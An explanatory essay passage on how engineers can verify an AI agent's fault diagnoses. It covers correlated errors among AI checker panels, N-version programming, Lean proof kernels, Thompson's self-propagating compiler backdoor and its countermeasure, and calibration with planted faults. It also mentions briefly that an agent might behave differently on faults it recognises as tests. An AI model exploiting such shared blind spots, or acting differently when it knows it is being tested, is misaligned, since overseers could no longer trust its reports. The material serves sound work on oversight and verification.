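For the order service, the engineer could raise the time limit to 30 seconds, change nothing else, and run the held-back tests. If the tests pass, they can't distinguish removing the cause from suppressing the symptom, so a later pass will be weak evidence that the agent's fix removed the cause. This check requires knowing how to cheat on the tests, which takes much less understanding than knowing how the cache works. The engineer could also try the opposite case by undoing change 137 completely. If that stops the early removals but the tests still fail, the tests may be too strict, or the agent may have blamed the wrong change.

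Finally, the engineer should take the fix out again. If the timeouts return at their old rate, about 3 of the next 59 runs should time out, and the chance of seeing none is again about 5%. Removing the fix shows whether it had any effect, but not what kind. The timeouts would return just as surely if the engineer removed a longer time limit, so the engineer has to combine this step with the predictions about the cache:

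| What the fix did | Timeouts in the tests when the engineer removes it | Early removals while it is in place |
|---|---|---|
| Removed the cause | Return | Stop |
| Suppressed the symptom | Return | Continue |
| Moved the failure beyond the tests | Return | Stop in the tests but continue in the shop |
| Nothing | Are as common as with the fix | Continue |

Removing a fix matters more after several attempts. If the agent keeps each failed fix and adds another, the tenth version contains ten edits. The last edit may have stopped the timeouts alone, or it may have worked only in combination with the third. The engineer can find out by removing the edits one at a time, but it is simpler to have the agent undo each failed fix before it tries the next.

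If a fix has to be undone, it is best to do so within days of its release, while few other changes depend on it. Microsoft's engineers couldn't quickly undo the July change with their usual tools because it was several months old, so they had to write and distribute a new update during the outage.

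## Adding more checkers

The engineer may still doubt that change 137 caused the timeouts. Asking a second model to review the diagnosis takes a few minutes, and so does asking a third. If all the checkers accept the diagnosis, the engineer will feel more confident, but their agreement is weaker evidence when they tend to make the same mistakes.

### The arithmetic of agreement

Suppose each checker accepts 10% of wrong diagnoses. If their misses are independent, meaning that one checker's miss doesn't change the chance of another's, two checkers will both accept 1% of wrong diagnoses, and three will all accept 0.1%.

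Now suppose that 3% of wrong diagnoses fool every checker of this kind. Each checker still accepts 10% overall, so it must accept about 7.2% of the others. If those remaining misses are independent, the totals are:

| Checkers that must all accept | Wrong diagnoses accepted, independent misses | Wrong diagnoses accepted, 3% fool everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.04% |
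| 10 | 0.00000001% | 3.00% |

The 3% are shared errors, mistakes that several checkers make because of something they have in common. The second checker catches almost two-thirds of the wrong diagnoses that got past the first. The third catches few more, and adding more checkers can't bring the total below 3%. The engineer can't tell from three acceptances which column applies.

More checkers can also mean rejecting more correct diagnoses. Take the earlier example in which the agent is right 60% of the time and each checker accepts 90% of correct diagnoses. If the checkers reject correct diagnoses independently, then for every 100 diagnoses:

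| Rule for accepting | Correct ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted, independent misses | Wrong ones accepted, 3% fool everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker accepts | 54 | 4 | 4 |
| At least two of three accept | 58.3 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| All three accept | 43.7 | 0.04 | 1.2 |

When checkers share errors, about 97% of accepted diagnoses are right under either three-checker rule. Requiring all three to agree means rejecting about 15 correct diagnoses to avoid accepting about 0.5 wrong ones.

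### Where shared errors come from

Copies of one model have the same habits. Claude blamed rising traffic each time Palcuie asked about the lost key-value cache, so another copy would probably have approved that diagnosis. Models from different companies may also have learned the same misconception from the same public text.

Checkers often rely on the same evidence too. If they all read a log from the wrong test run, they may all accept the same wrong diagnosis. A mistaken specification, such as the ten-second reservation rule, has the same effect.

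A checker may also be influenced by reading the first diagnosis. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) describes early experiments in which an agent tended to adopt whatever cause the person reporting a fault had suggested. A checker that reads "change 137 broke the cache" before it opens the logs could easily adopt that diagnosis too.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

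Some problems have parts that everyone finds hard, even people who work separately. This matters for N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and the system uses whichever output most versions agree on. The system can be very reliable if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

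Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They gave all the students the same specification and told them not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

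Six versions never failed, and even the worst was right on more than 99% of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on only about 127 tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

About half of the faults involved more than one version. For example, the program had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line, and more than one student checked for an angle of zero but forgot that 180 degrees also means a straight line. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first version also failed in all 37 of those cases.

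Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which they had revised after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities. Among other explanations, they suggested that ordinary testing catches the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. Similarly, in the arithmetic above, wrong diagnoses that would fool every checker make up 30% of those that get past one checker and 86% of those that get past two.

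Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and the researchers answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had described it inaccurately. The researchers had tested only one fairly short program, and they thought N-version programming might still work, though less well than it would if the versions failed independently.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI. They gave the original specification to 23 models in five coding tools and had each write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 versions, 48 passed the first 200 tests. On a million further tests, two or more versions failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected from independent failures.

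Writing the programs in different languages barely helped. Shape of Code counted the joint failures within each language and got 426 for Pascal and 424 each for Python and Rust, so almost the same inputs must have caused failures in all three. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson saw no ambiguity behind the common faults in their experiment, so researchers can disagree even about what causes a shared error.

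Voting still helped considerably. Single versions failed 387 times on average, but groups of three using a majority vote failed 131 times. About two-thirds of the possible groups never failed.

### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choices would have matched 33% of the time. In a second dataset, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors than models from different companies, but accurate models shared many errors even across companies.

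Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade the answers of others. A model tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer. A checker could approve an agent's wrong diagnosis for the same reason.

Researchers often measure shared errors by correlation. A correlation of 0 means that knowing where one model was wrong says nothing about where another was, and 1 means that they were wrong on exactly the same items. If n judges have an average correlation of r, they carry about as much information as this many independent judges:

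n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families. Each model classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

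Kohli's panel included some old models, but newer models share errors too. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 cases. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 AI judges to check labels for online shopping, and also found that the panel was equivalent to far fewer independent ones.

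| Panel | Average correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open models, each with two prompts (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| 21 judges (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |

Hossain and colleagues warn that the correlations in the last column don't predict how accurate a majority vote will be, so a panel shouldn't be chosen by them alone. The three leading models have the highest correlation partly because they make so few mistakes, which are probably on the hardest cases. Their accuracy and correlation imply that any two of them are wrong together on about 5% of cases, compared with about 16% for two of the small models using the same style of prompt.

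Correlations can be even higher when models predict events. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from three companies forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The correlation among human forecasters' errors is usually 0.1 to 0.3.

These studies used questions with fixed options or numerical forecasts. Diagnosing a root cause is more open-ended, so two wrong diagnoses may be less likely to match. But a checker can still accept the agent's wrong diagnosis if it sounds plausible, even if the checker would not have produced the same one itself.

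### Five analysts for a driverless truck

Seegers and colleagues built a layered system for Volvo's driverless mining trucks. When a truck misbehaves, engineers may have only a brief report and several gigabytes of recordings. The system works like this:

1. An agent rewrites the report to describe only the symptoms. If the reporter suggested a cause, the agent sets that theory aside.
2. Conventional software picks out unusual signals and events, and a model condenses them into a timeline and a summary of the truck's state.
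3. Up to five analysts study this material in separate sessions. One builds a tree of possible faults, another looks for alternative explanations, a third traces the code, and a fourth looks through recent code changes. Only the fifth sees the reporter's theory, and it must look for evidence on both sides.
4. An agent merges matching hypotheses and another rates them. A fixed formula then ranks them, partly by how many analysts proposed each one.

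The analysts use different methods, and only some have seen the reporter's theory, but they all use Claude Sonnet 5 and work from the same timeline. If a cause leaves no unusual signal, it may never reach the timeline, and then all of them may miss it. In an earlier version, each analyst searched the recordings separately, which cost more than twice as much per incident.

On 12 past incidents, the system's top three hypotheses included the faulty file in 10 cases, compared with 8 for a single agent with the same model and tools. The system cost about $8.69 per incident and the single agent $0.94. The researchers say ordinary variation between runs could explain the two-case difference.

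One incident shows both the value of separate analysts and the danger of counting their votes. A truck with a reduced speed limit stopped at the edge of a ramp above a drop, and in some repeat runs it drove onto the edge. The truck had briefly exceeded its limit, which switched off the search for dangerous terrain, so it no longer detected the edge. The reporter had noticed the excess speed but blamed the speed control, and all three of the single agent's hypotheses followed that theory. One analyst that hadn't seen the theory found the actual cause. The system ranked its hypothesis third, partly because no other analyst had proposed it.

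In another incident, only the analyst that had seen the reporter's theory found an explanation that both human experts gave full marks, so ignoring the reporter would have been a mistake.

In nine cases, at least one expert accepted a hypothesis. In eight of these, two or more analysts had contributed to the highest-ranked accepted hypothesis. This is only weak evidence that agreement indicates correctness, because analysts may agree just as often on hypotheses that experts reject. Judged by the more generous expert, the system ranked a correct hypothesis first in 7 of 9 cases, compared with 4.7 expected from a random order, but judged by the stricter expert, its ranking did no better than chance.

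The experts disagreed a lot. One accepted a hypothesis in nine cases and the other in only four, although both knew the software and could see the actual fix. If an engineer relied on just one expert, their impression of the system would depend heavily on which one.

### Three judges and 1,496 failures

*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool of the same name that finds the step at fault when a team of AI agents fails a task. The researchers used agreement between models to determine the correct root causes for its training examples. They showed 1,496 failed runs to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, and each model read the whole run and named one step.

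| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All valid answers agreed | 766 | 51% |
| Two of three agreed | 346 | 23% |
| Sent to people for review | 384 | 26% |

So much agreement can't be luck. The failed runs averaged 26 steps, and if three judges each picked one of 26 steps at random, they would all agree about once in 700 runs. The judges must have been responding to something in the records, but it may have been the most obvious mistake rather than the one that decided the outcome.

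Jin and colleagues define a root cause as the earliest step whose correction would make the run succeed. Rerunning the system with that step corrected would test this directly, but the researchers describe only votes and manual review as their labelling methods. A unanimous label therefore shows that the models read the record the same way, but not whether correcting that step would have made the run succeed.

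Other results from the same paper are a reason for caution about unanimous labels. Jin and colleagues tested three other models on the human-labeled collection Who&When, using the same method of reading a whole run at once. The best model matched the human labels in only 27% of cases on the easier part. If each of the three judges were right that rarely, they could all be right in at most 27% of runs, so nearly a quarter of all runs would have a unanimous but wrong label. The judges may have done much better, though, and Ma and colleagues doubted many of the Who&When labels.

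The labels contain useful information. After training on them, ReCast matched 45% of the human labels on one part of Who&When and 33% on the other, compared with 16% and 6% for random guesses. But ReCast could have improved this much even if a fairly large share of its training labels were wrong.

### Copies, other models and other kinds of check

A second copy of the same model adds the least, because its errors overlap most with those of the first. Hossain and colleagues trained one small model twice, changing only the random starting point, and the errors of the two versions had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation between models' errors was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families.

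The benefit of using a model from a different company is less clear among strong models. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three versions of Google's Gemini. A newer version from the same company can help. In Anthropic's later test, Opus 4.7 found the Claude Code bug that Opus 4.6 had missed.

Rewording the question had almost no effect on Kohli's panel, which was still equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When the models reasoned step by step, the panel was equivalent to only 1.9.

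Hossain and colleagues found far less overlap between the mistakes of strong and weak models, with an average correlation of 0.07. Adding five weak models to six strong ones doubled the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8 and raised the majority vote's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. But a checker can make different mistakes simply because it makes more of them, and GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3% without the other eight models.

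A better way to get different mistakes is to use a different kind of check:

| Second checker | What it may share with the diagnosing agent | What it could catch | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the model | Training, habits and logs | A misread timestamp | A misconception the model has learned |
| A model from another company | Some training data and the logs | Some habits of the first model | A log from the wrong run |
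| A test without change 137 | The specification, if the agent wrote the test | Blame on a harmless change | The right change with the wrong mechanism |
| A replay of a failing run | The recording | A cache removal that never happened | Anything the recorder didn't save |
| A person who knows what the shop wants | The agent's summary | The ten-second reservation | A plausible technical mistake |

Suppose three models together accept 3% of wrong diagnoses because they share errors, and a test accepts 10% of wrong diagnoses for unrelated reasons. Together, the four checks accept 0.3%. Adding seven more models of the same kind instead of the test would leave the figure at 3%, even though each model is a better checker than the test by itself.

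This works only if the reasons are unrelated. If the timeouts stop only because the rebuild emptied the cache, a model reading the results and a person looking at the graph could both take this as proof that change 137 caused them. The engineer would then have three kinds of checker relying on the same piece of evidence.

### What dependent checkers are good for

Adding a checker is often worthwhile even when the checkers share errors. In the first example, the second checker cut the accepted wrong diagnoses from 10% to 3.5%. The panel in *SynthAVE* outperformed each of its members, although its 21 judges were equivalent to only 2.6 independent judges. A review by another model usually costs much less than an afternoon of an engineer's time, and it may catch an invented log entry or a supposed cause that came after its effect.

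A panel can do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. But a team can find its best model only by testing all of them on cases with known answers. Without such cases, a vote at least keeps the team from relying on the worst model.

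Disagreement among checkers is often more useful than agreement because it shows people where to look for errors. Kohli's panel was right on 90.9% of the items where all nine models agreed and on 63.1% of the rest. The rest contained about 90% of the panel's mistakes, so people who reviewed only those items would find most of the errors, but they would still have to read 68% of the total.

Knight and Leveson describe two control systems that relied on disagreement between programs in this way, without needing to identify which program was right. Two programs controlled the Airbus A310's wing slats and flaps, and if their outputs differed by too much, the system disconnected and backup procedures took over. Railway signals in the Gothenburg area turned red if two programs gave different results.

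Reviewing only disagreements will never expose an error that every checker shares. The engineer should therefore also use a different method, such as an experiment, to check a random sample of the diagnoses that every checker accepted. If all 59 diagnoses in a sample are correct, the error rate among unanimously accepted diagnoses is probably below 5%, by the same calculation as for 59 test runs without a timeout.

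The engineer can also ask other models for rival explanations instead of votes. In the Colombian law study, 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of the 15 models, but the majority often outvoted the correct answer. For the order service, the engineer could give several models the logs without the first diagnosis and ask each to list possible causes. Only one of them would need to include the machine restarts.

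## Where the chain of checkers can stop

The engineer can test the claim about change 137 with experiments, replays and reviews, but each of these depends on something else. An experiment, for example, depends on the script that builds the service without the change. If an agent wrote that script, somebody should perhaps check it too, and then check whatever they used to check it.

Philosophers have faced the same problem since antiquity. Knowing something seems to require a good reason, and a reason seems to be good only if another good reason backs it. This problem is often called Agrippa's trilemma, as Atkinson and Peijnenburg note in *Fading Foundations* (2017). Like a chain of checkers, a chain of reasons can stop at something people accept without a further reason, loop back so that beliefs support one another, or continue forever. Stopping seems arbitrary, looping back seems to be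 circular reasoning, and nobody can finish an endless chain.

### Stopping at a simple checker

Stopping is less arbitrary if the last checker is simple enough for people to see that it works. The computer scientists Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed this idea, which they called program checking. A program checker tests only the answer a program has just given, not whether the program is always right.

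Casting out nines, an old trick for checking multiplication, shows how little a checker may need to know. You add up the digits of each number until one digit remains. For 137 × 52 = 7,124, 137 becomes 2 and 52 becomes 7. Their product, 14, becomes 5, and so does 7,124. The wrong answer 7,134 becomes 6, so the trick catches it. But the wrong answer 7,214, which swaps two digits, also becomes 5 and passes.

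Adding digits is a way to compare remainders after division by 9. A checker that picks its divisor at random does not miss the same errors every time, and dividing by 7 would expose the swapped digits. Blum and Kannan's checkers use randomness in a similar way, so a wrong answer is unlikely to pass several rounds.

*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes a stricter requirement for the program. A certifying algorithm must produce a witness along with every answer. Suppose the shop wants to know whether it can split its programs between two test machines when some pairs clash and can't share a machine. If the answer is "yes", the witness is a list of which program goes where. If the answer is "no", the witness is a loop with an odd number of programs, each of which clashes with the next. For example, pricing may clash with search, search with payment, and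 payment with pricing. If pricing goes on the first machine, search must go on the second, so payment must go on the first, where it clashes with pricing.

Anyone can confirm those three clashes without knowing how the program found the loop, or even that such a loop exists whenever the answer is "no". If the check fails, they can reject the answer without working out whether the answer or the witness was at fault. McConnell and colleagues add that, besides a simple checker, the user needs to understand why the witness proves the answer.

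### Proof kernels

Mathematicians now rely on this arrangement for work that nobody could check by hand. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI models write proofs, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* explains that a complicated, untrusted program may search for a proof, as long as it produces a complete certificate that an independent checker can verify. The kernel is part of the trusted base (the parts of a checking procedure that people accept without a further check), but the AI that wrote the proof is not.

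In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. In November, mathematicians used a Lean checker to confirm an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so nobody had to trust the model that found it.

But kernels can have bugs. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture that Ramana Kumar produced with AI assistance in July. Lean's kernel accepted it because its code for one complicated kind of definition lacked a check. A week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, also accepted it because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers fixed the kernel an hour after receiving a report.

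Paulson (2026) argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that the second checker had been no help. He created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, and he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had passed. He recommends smaller kernels, with complicated features built on top of them instead of inside them. Two days later, however, de Moura reported that an AI system at OpenAI had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. A second checker can catch errors that the first one misses, although the Collatz proof shows that some errors can get past both.

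Lean's developers have since gone further and proved that a checker works. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels (de Moura, 2026)* introduces con-leche, which Claude wrote under close human supervision, together with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction. Mathematicians used this checker for the Riemann hypothesis. The proof about con-leche assumes that set theory is consistent and relies on the official Lean kernel, which checked it. If that kernel has another bug, it might have accepted a faulty proof. Even then, con-leche would accept a false theorem only if con-leche itself had a fault and the theorem's proof happened to exploit it.

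*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that a public comparison now includes 36 Lean checkers. Breitner, who supervised con-leche, has never seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

The trusted base is also larger than the kernel. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, shows a nonsensical proof with ticks beside it that suggest Lean has approved it. The bug was in a function that cuts pieces out of text, not in the kernel. An engineer who sees a green tick next to a test of the order service is also trusting the program that draws the tick.

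### What a proof leaves to people

A kernel can check that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the one people care about. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. The Lean version looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

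In that example, people would discover the mistake when nobody could prove the statement. But sometimes a statement is true and weaker than it should be. The Xena Project reports that of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 came with code that never states the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise. One paper announces a proof of a conjecture from 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the same paper.

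Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a similar audit of the 26 Lean proofs behind that website's pages. Six kernels accepted all 26 proofs, but 13 statements on the pages were stronger than what the files proved, and adding more kernels would not have revealed this.

Reading the statement usually takes far less work than reading the proof. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, but the statement fits on one. One exception is an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem in algebra. The proof relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena Project's blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked a crucial part of them.

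For the order service, an agent might prove that, with its one-line fix, the eviction function never removes an entry that an order requests within the next minute. A kernel could check the proof, so the engineer would never have to read it. Somebody would still have to judge whether removing such entries had caused the timeouts, because the proof would hold even if a slow network had caused them all.

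The same gap exists when the witness is a test. A computer can confirm that the test fails with change 137 and passes without it, but a person has to decide whether that failure represents what went wrong for customers. Proving a theorem only requires establishing its statement, but a diagnosis also has to describe correctly what happened and what the shop wanted instead. No certificate can show that it does, so only parts of a diagnosis can be certified.

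### Thompson's compiler

Programmers usually read source code, but a computer runs a binary, the machine instructions that a compiler produces from the source. Anyone who trusts a program after reading its source also trusts the compiler. Thompson (1984) explains in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* how to abuse that trust.

Thompson changed the source of a compiler so that it added a secret password whenever it compiled the Unix login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second change, which recognised when the compiler was compiling itself and put both changes into the new binary. After compiling this version once, he could delete both changes from the source. The source of both programs then showed no sign of the password, but each new compiler binary would still add it to the login program.

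Thompson concluded that no amount of reading source code can protect people from code they can't trust, and that similar tricks in lower-level software or hardware would be even harder to find. His attack is a concrete example of the regress, in which an attacker has compromised one of the checkers.

A reply came from another programmer, Henry Spencer, in 1998, and Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, worked it out in detail. It needs a second compiler, which may be slow and much less polished than the suspect one:

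1. Use the suspect compiler to compile its own source, and confirm that it reproduces itself exactly.
2. Compile the same source with the second compiler. The result has different machine instructions from the suspect, because the second compiler translates in its own way, but it should behave as the source says.
3. Use that result to compile the source once more.
4. Compare the final binary with the suspect, bit by bit.

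If the suspect compiler is clean, the two binaries will match, because two programs that follow the same source should give the same output. If it contains Thompson's attack, they will differ, because the second compiler presumably didn't add it. The test works even if the second compiler is malicious, as long as its malicious code doesn't affect this particular result. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in a matching way.

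With this method, no single compiler has to be trustworthy by itself, but a trusted base remains. The engineer must still trust the computer that compares the binaries. A match shows only that the binary corresponds to the source, so somebody still has to read the source for attacks written there openly.

Lean's developers use a similar idea. A bug in Lean's compiler could break con-leche even though its proof is correct, so they translated con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same method. De Moura thinks the Lean and Rust compilers are very unlikely to have the same bug.

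To check the script that removes change 137, the engineer could have a colleague assemble the same version in a different way, without reading the script, and compare the resulting files. If they match, the script probably removed the whole change. Both versions would still run on the same machines and use the same clock to decide what counts as a timeout.

### Letting checks support one another

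The second classical response does without a final checker. The builds, the logs and the experiments each make the others more believable, so the diagnosis doesn't depend on any one of them alone. But a set of claims can agree and still be wrong, as with the shop's ten-second reservations.

The sociologist Harry Collins found a loop of this kind in physics. Around 1970, Joseph Weber reported that large aluminium bars had detected gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space. Others built detectors and found nothing. To decide who was right, physicists needed to know which detectors worked. A working detector would find the waves if they were there and nothing if they weren't, but physicists disagreed about whether they were there. In *Changing Order* (1985), Collins called this the experimenter's regress, and argued that physicists had ended it partly through social agreement because the experiments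 alone couldn't settle the dispute.

The engineer could get stuck in the same loop with the order service. A good diagnoser names the true cause, but the engineer would already need a good diagnoser to tell whether the cause named for the timeouts is the true one.

Allan Franklin, a physicist turned philosopher of science, answered Collins in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1994). Physicists could test a detector without knowing whether gravitational waves existed, by giving the bar a small push of known energy and checking whether the detector registered it. Franklin called this calibration. Weber's critics had done it, and their method of analysis detected the artificial pulses better than Weber's did.

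Weber could reply that real waves might look different from the pulses, and that his method might detect them better. The critics therefore also ran his method on their own data, and still found no waves. Franklin also points to plain mistakes in Weber's work, such as reporting matching signals in two detectors when the recordings he compared were more than four hours apart.

Collins did not accept that calibration ends the regress, because calibration assumes that the artificial signal is similar enough to the real one. It does assume this, but the assumption is narrower than "this detector works", and physicists can argue about it using what they know of the bar and the pulse.

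### Planting known faults

An engineer can measure how reliably the agent diagnoses faults by planting some in a copy of the order service and asking the agent to explain the failures. The engineer knows the right answers in advance, as with the injected faults in OpenRCA 2.0, and so can mark the agent's answers without needing a better diagnoser. If the agent correctly diagnoses 80 of 100 planted faults, its success rate on faults of that kind is probably between about 71% and 87%.

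Calibration is even more useful for the checker. In the first section, the engineer couldn't tell whether the second agent accepted 80% of wrong diagnoses or 10%. The engineer can find out by writing ten diagnoses that are certainly wrong, mixing them with correct ones, and counting how many of the ten the checker accepts. A checker that accepts 80% of wrong diagnoses has about a 0.6% chance of accepting fewer than five, and one that accepts 10% has about a 0.2% chance of accepting five or more. Ten wrong diagnoses are therefore enough to tell these two checkers apart, and the engineer can write them without being able to diagnose the timeouts.

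People who build checkers already test them on deliberate mistakes. In *Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool*, Regehr and Livinskii looked for mistakes missed by Alive2, a tool that checks whether a compiler has preserved a function's meaning while trying to make it faster. The compiler they used makes few mistakes, so they created their own. They generated random functions, altered each one slightly, ran both versions, and kept only the pairs that gave different results. Alive2 should report an error for every such pair.

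The Lean Kernel Arena, the public comparison of Lean checkers, ranks them first by how few invalid proofs they accept, and only then by how few valid proofs they reject and how fast they are. An engineer choosing a checker for diagnoses could sensibly use the same order. Google's *AI in SRE* predicts that the people who keep the company's services running will spend more time preparing "Golden Data" for evaluating agents and less time handling failures directly.

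Collins's objection applies to all of this, because planted faults may not resemble natural ones. A planted fault is usually a single edit that causes a failure at once. A natural fault may cause a failure only when several conditions occur together, and it can stay hidden for months, as in the Microsoft outage. People also plant only the kinds of fault they can think of. A fault that nobody would write by accident may stand out to an agent reading the code.

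Suppose the agent correctly diagnoses 90% of planted single-edit faults. If a third of the order service's real failures need two causes together, and the agent is right about only 40% of those and 90% of the rest, its overall success rate is about 73%. The test with planted faults would then overstate its success rate by about 17 percentage points.

The engineer can make planted faults more realistic by bringing back old faults whose causes the team has confirmed by experiment, although an agent that can read the project's history might look up the answer. The engineer can also plant two changes that cause a failure only in combination. The agent shouldn't know which failures are planted, because it might work harder on them.

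Physicists did something similar in 2010, when a few people working on the LIGO and Virgo gravitational-wave detectors secretly added an artificial signal to the data. The other researchers spent months analysing it and had a paper ready before they learned the signal was artificial. This tested the whole process, including the researchers themselves.

The engineer can also compare the calibration with real cases. If the agent is right about 90% of planted faults but experiments confirm only half of its diagnoses of real failures, the planted faults are too easy. The two methods give each other some support, because the engineer can correct the calibration with experiments and then use it to judge how far to trust diagnoses that no experiment can test.

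### An endless chain

Atkinson and Peijnenburg argue that an endless chain of reasons can justify a claim, although most people think it can't because the support never starts anywhere. They argue that good reasons usually make a claim probable rather than certain, and that this changes how much the far end of a chain matters.

To apply their argument to diagnosis, let A<sub>0</sub> be the claim that the agent is right about change 137. Let A<sub>1</sub> be the claim that the first checker judged the diagnosis soundly, A<sub>2</sub> the claim that somebody judged the first checker soundly, and so on. Suppose each claim has a probability a of being true if the next one is true, and b if the next one is false. Then:

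P(A<sub>n</sub>) = a × P(A<sub>n+1</sub>) + b × (1 − P(A<sub>n+1</sub>)) = b + (a − b) × P(A<sub>n+1</sub>)

With a = 0.95 and b = 0.40, the diagnosis has a 40% chance of being right even if the first checker judged badly. Since a − b = 0.55, each link passes on only 55% of any change in the link above it. A change two links up shrinks to about 30% of its original size (0.55 × 0.55) by the time it reaches the diagnosis.

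The table shows the probability that the diagnosis is right if the engineer stops at a given link and assumes either the worst or the best about that link.

| Link where the engineer stops | Diagnosis is right if that link is certainly false | Diagnosis is right if that link is certainly true | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.17 |
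| 4 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.887 | 0.889 | 0.003 |

The fifth link can change the result by at most about 0.05, whatever the engineer believes about it. As the chain gets longer, both columns approach b ÷ (1 − a + b), which is about 0.89. An endless chain would therefore give the diagnosis a definite probability, even with no last link.

The influence fades because b is well above zero. If a diagnosis were right exactly when its checker was sound, and each checker were sound exactly when its own checker was, then a would be 1 and b would be 0, and a doubt at the thousandth link would matter as much as one at the first. Even with a = 0.99 and b = 0.05, the fifth link could still change the probability that the diagnosis is right by 0.73. The influence fades faster when the diagnosis has support of its own, such as a witness, than when it depends entirely on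 the checkers.

The main objection is that the engineer has to know a and b. The endless chain would give 0.67 if b were 0.10 instead of 0.40, and 0.92 if b were 0.60. Uncertainty about these two numbers doesn't fade as the chain gets longer. A sceptic can demand a reason for believing them, then a reason for that reason, which restarts the regress.

The calculation also holds a and b fixed while the distant link changes, which may be wrong when checkers share errors. If the engineer learns that the fifth checker is unreliable because of a tendency common to all the related checkers, the engineer has reason to doubt the first checker too, and a will fall along the whole chain.

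Planted faults can supply rough values for the first link. In 100 cases with known answers, the engineer can count how often the diagnosis was right when the checker's reasoning was sound and how often it was right when the reasoning was flawed. This again relies on planted faults resembling natural ones. But an afternoon is probably better spent measuring the first checker than adding a fifth, because measuring the first can change the result far more.

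### Where operators stop

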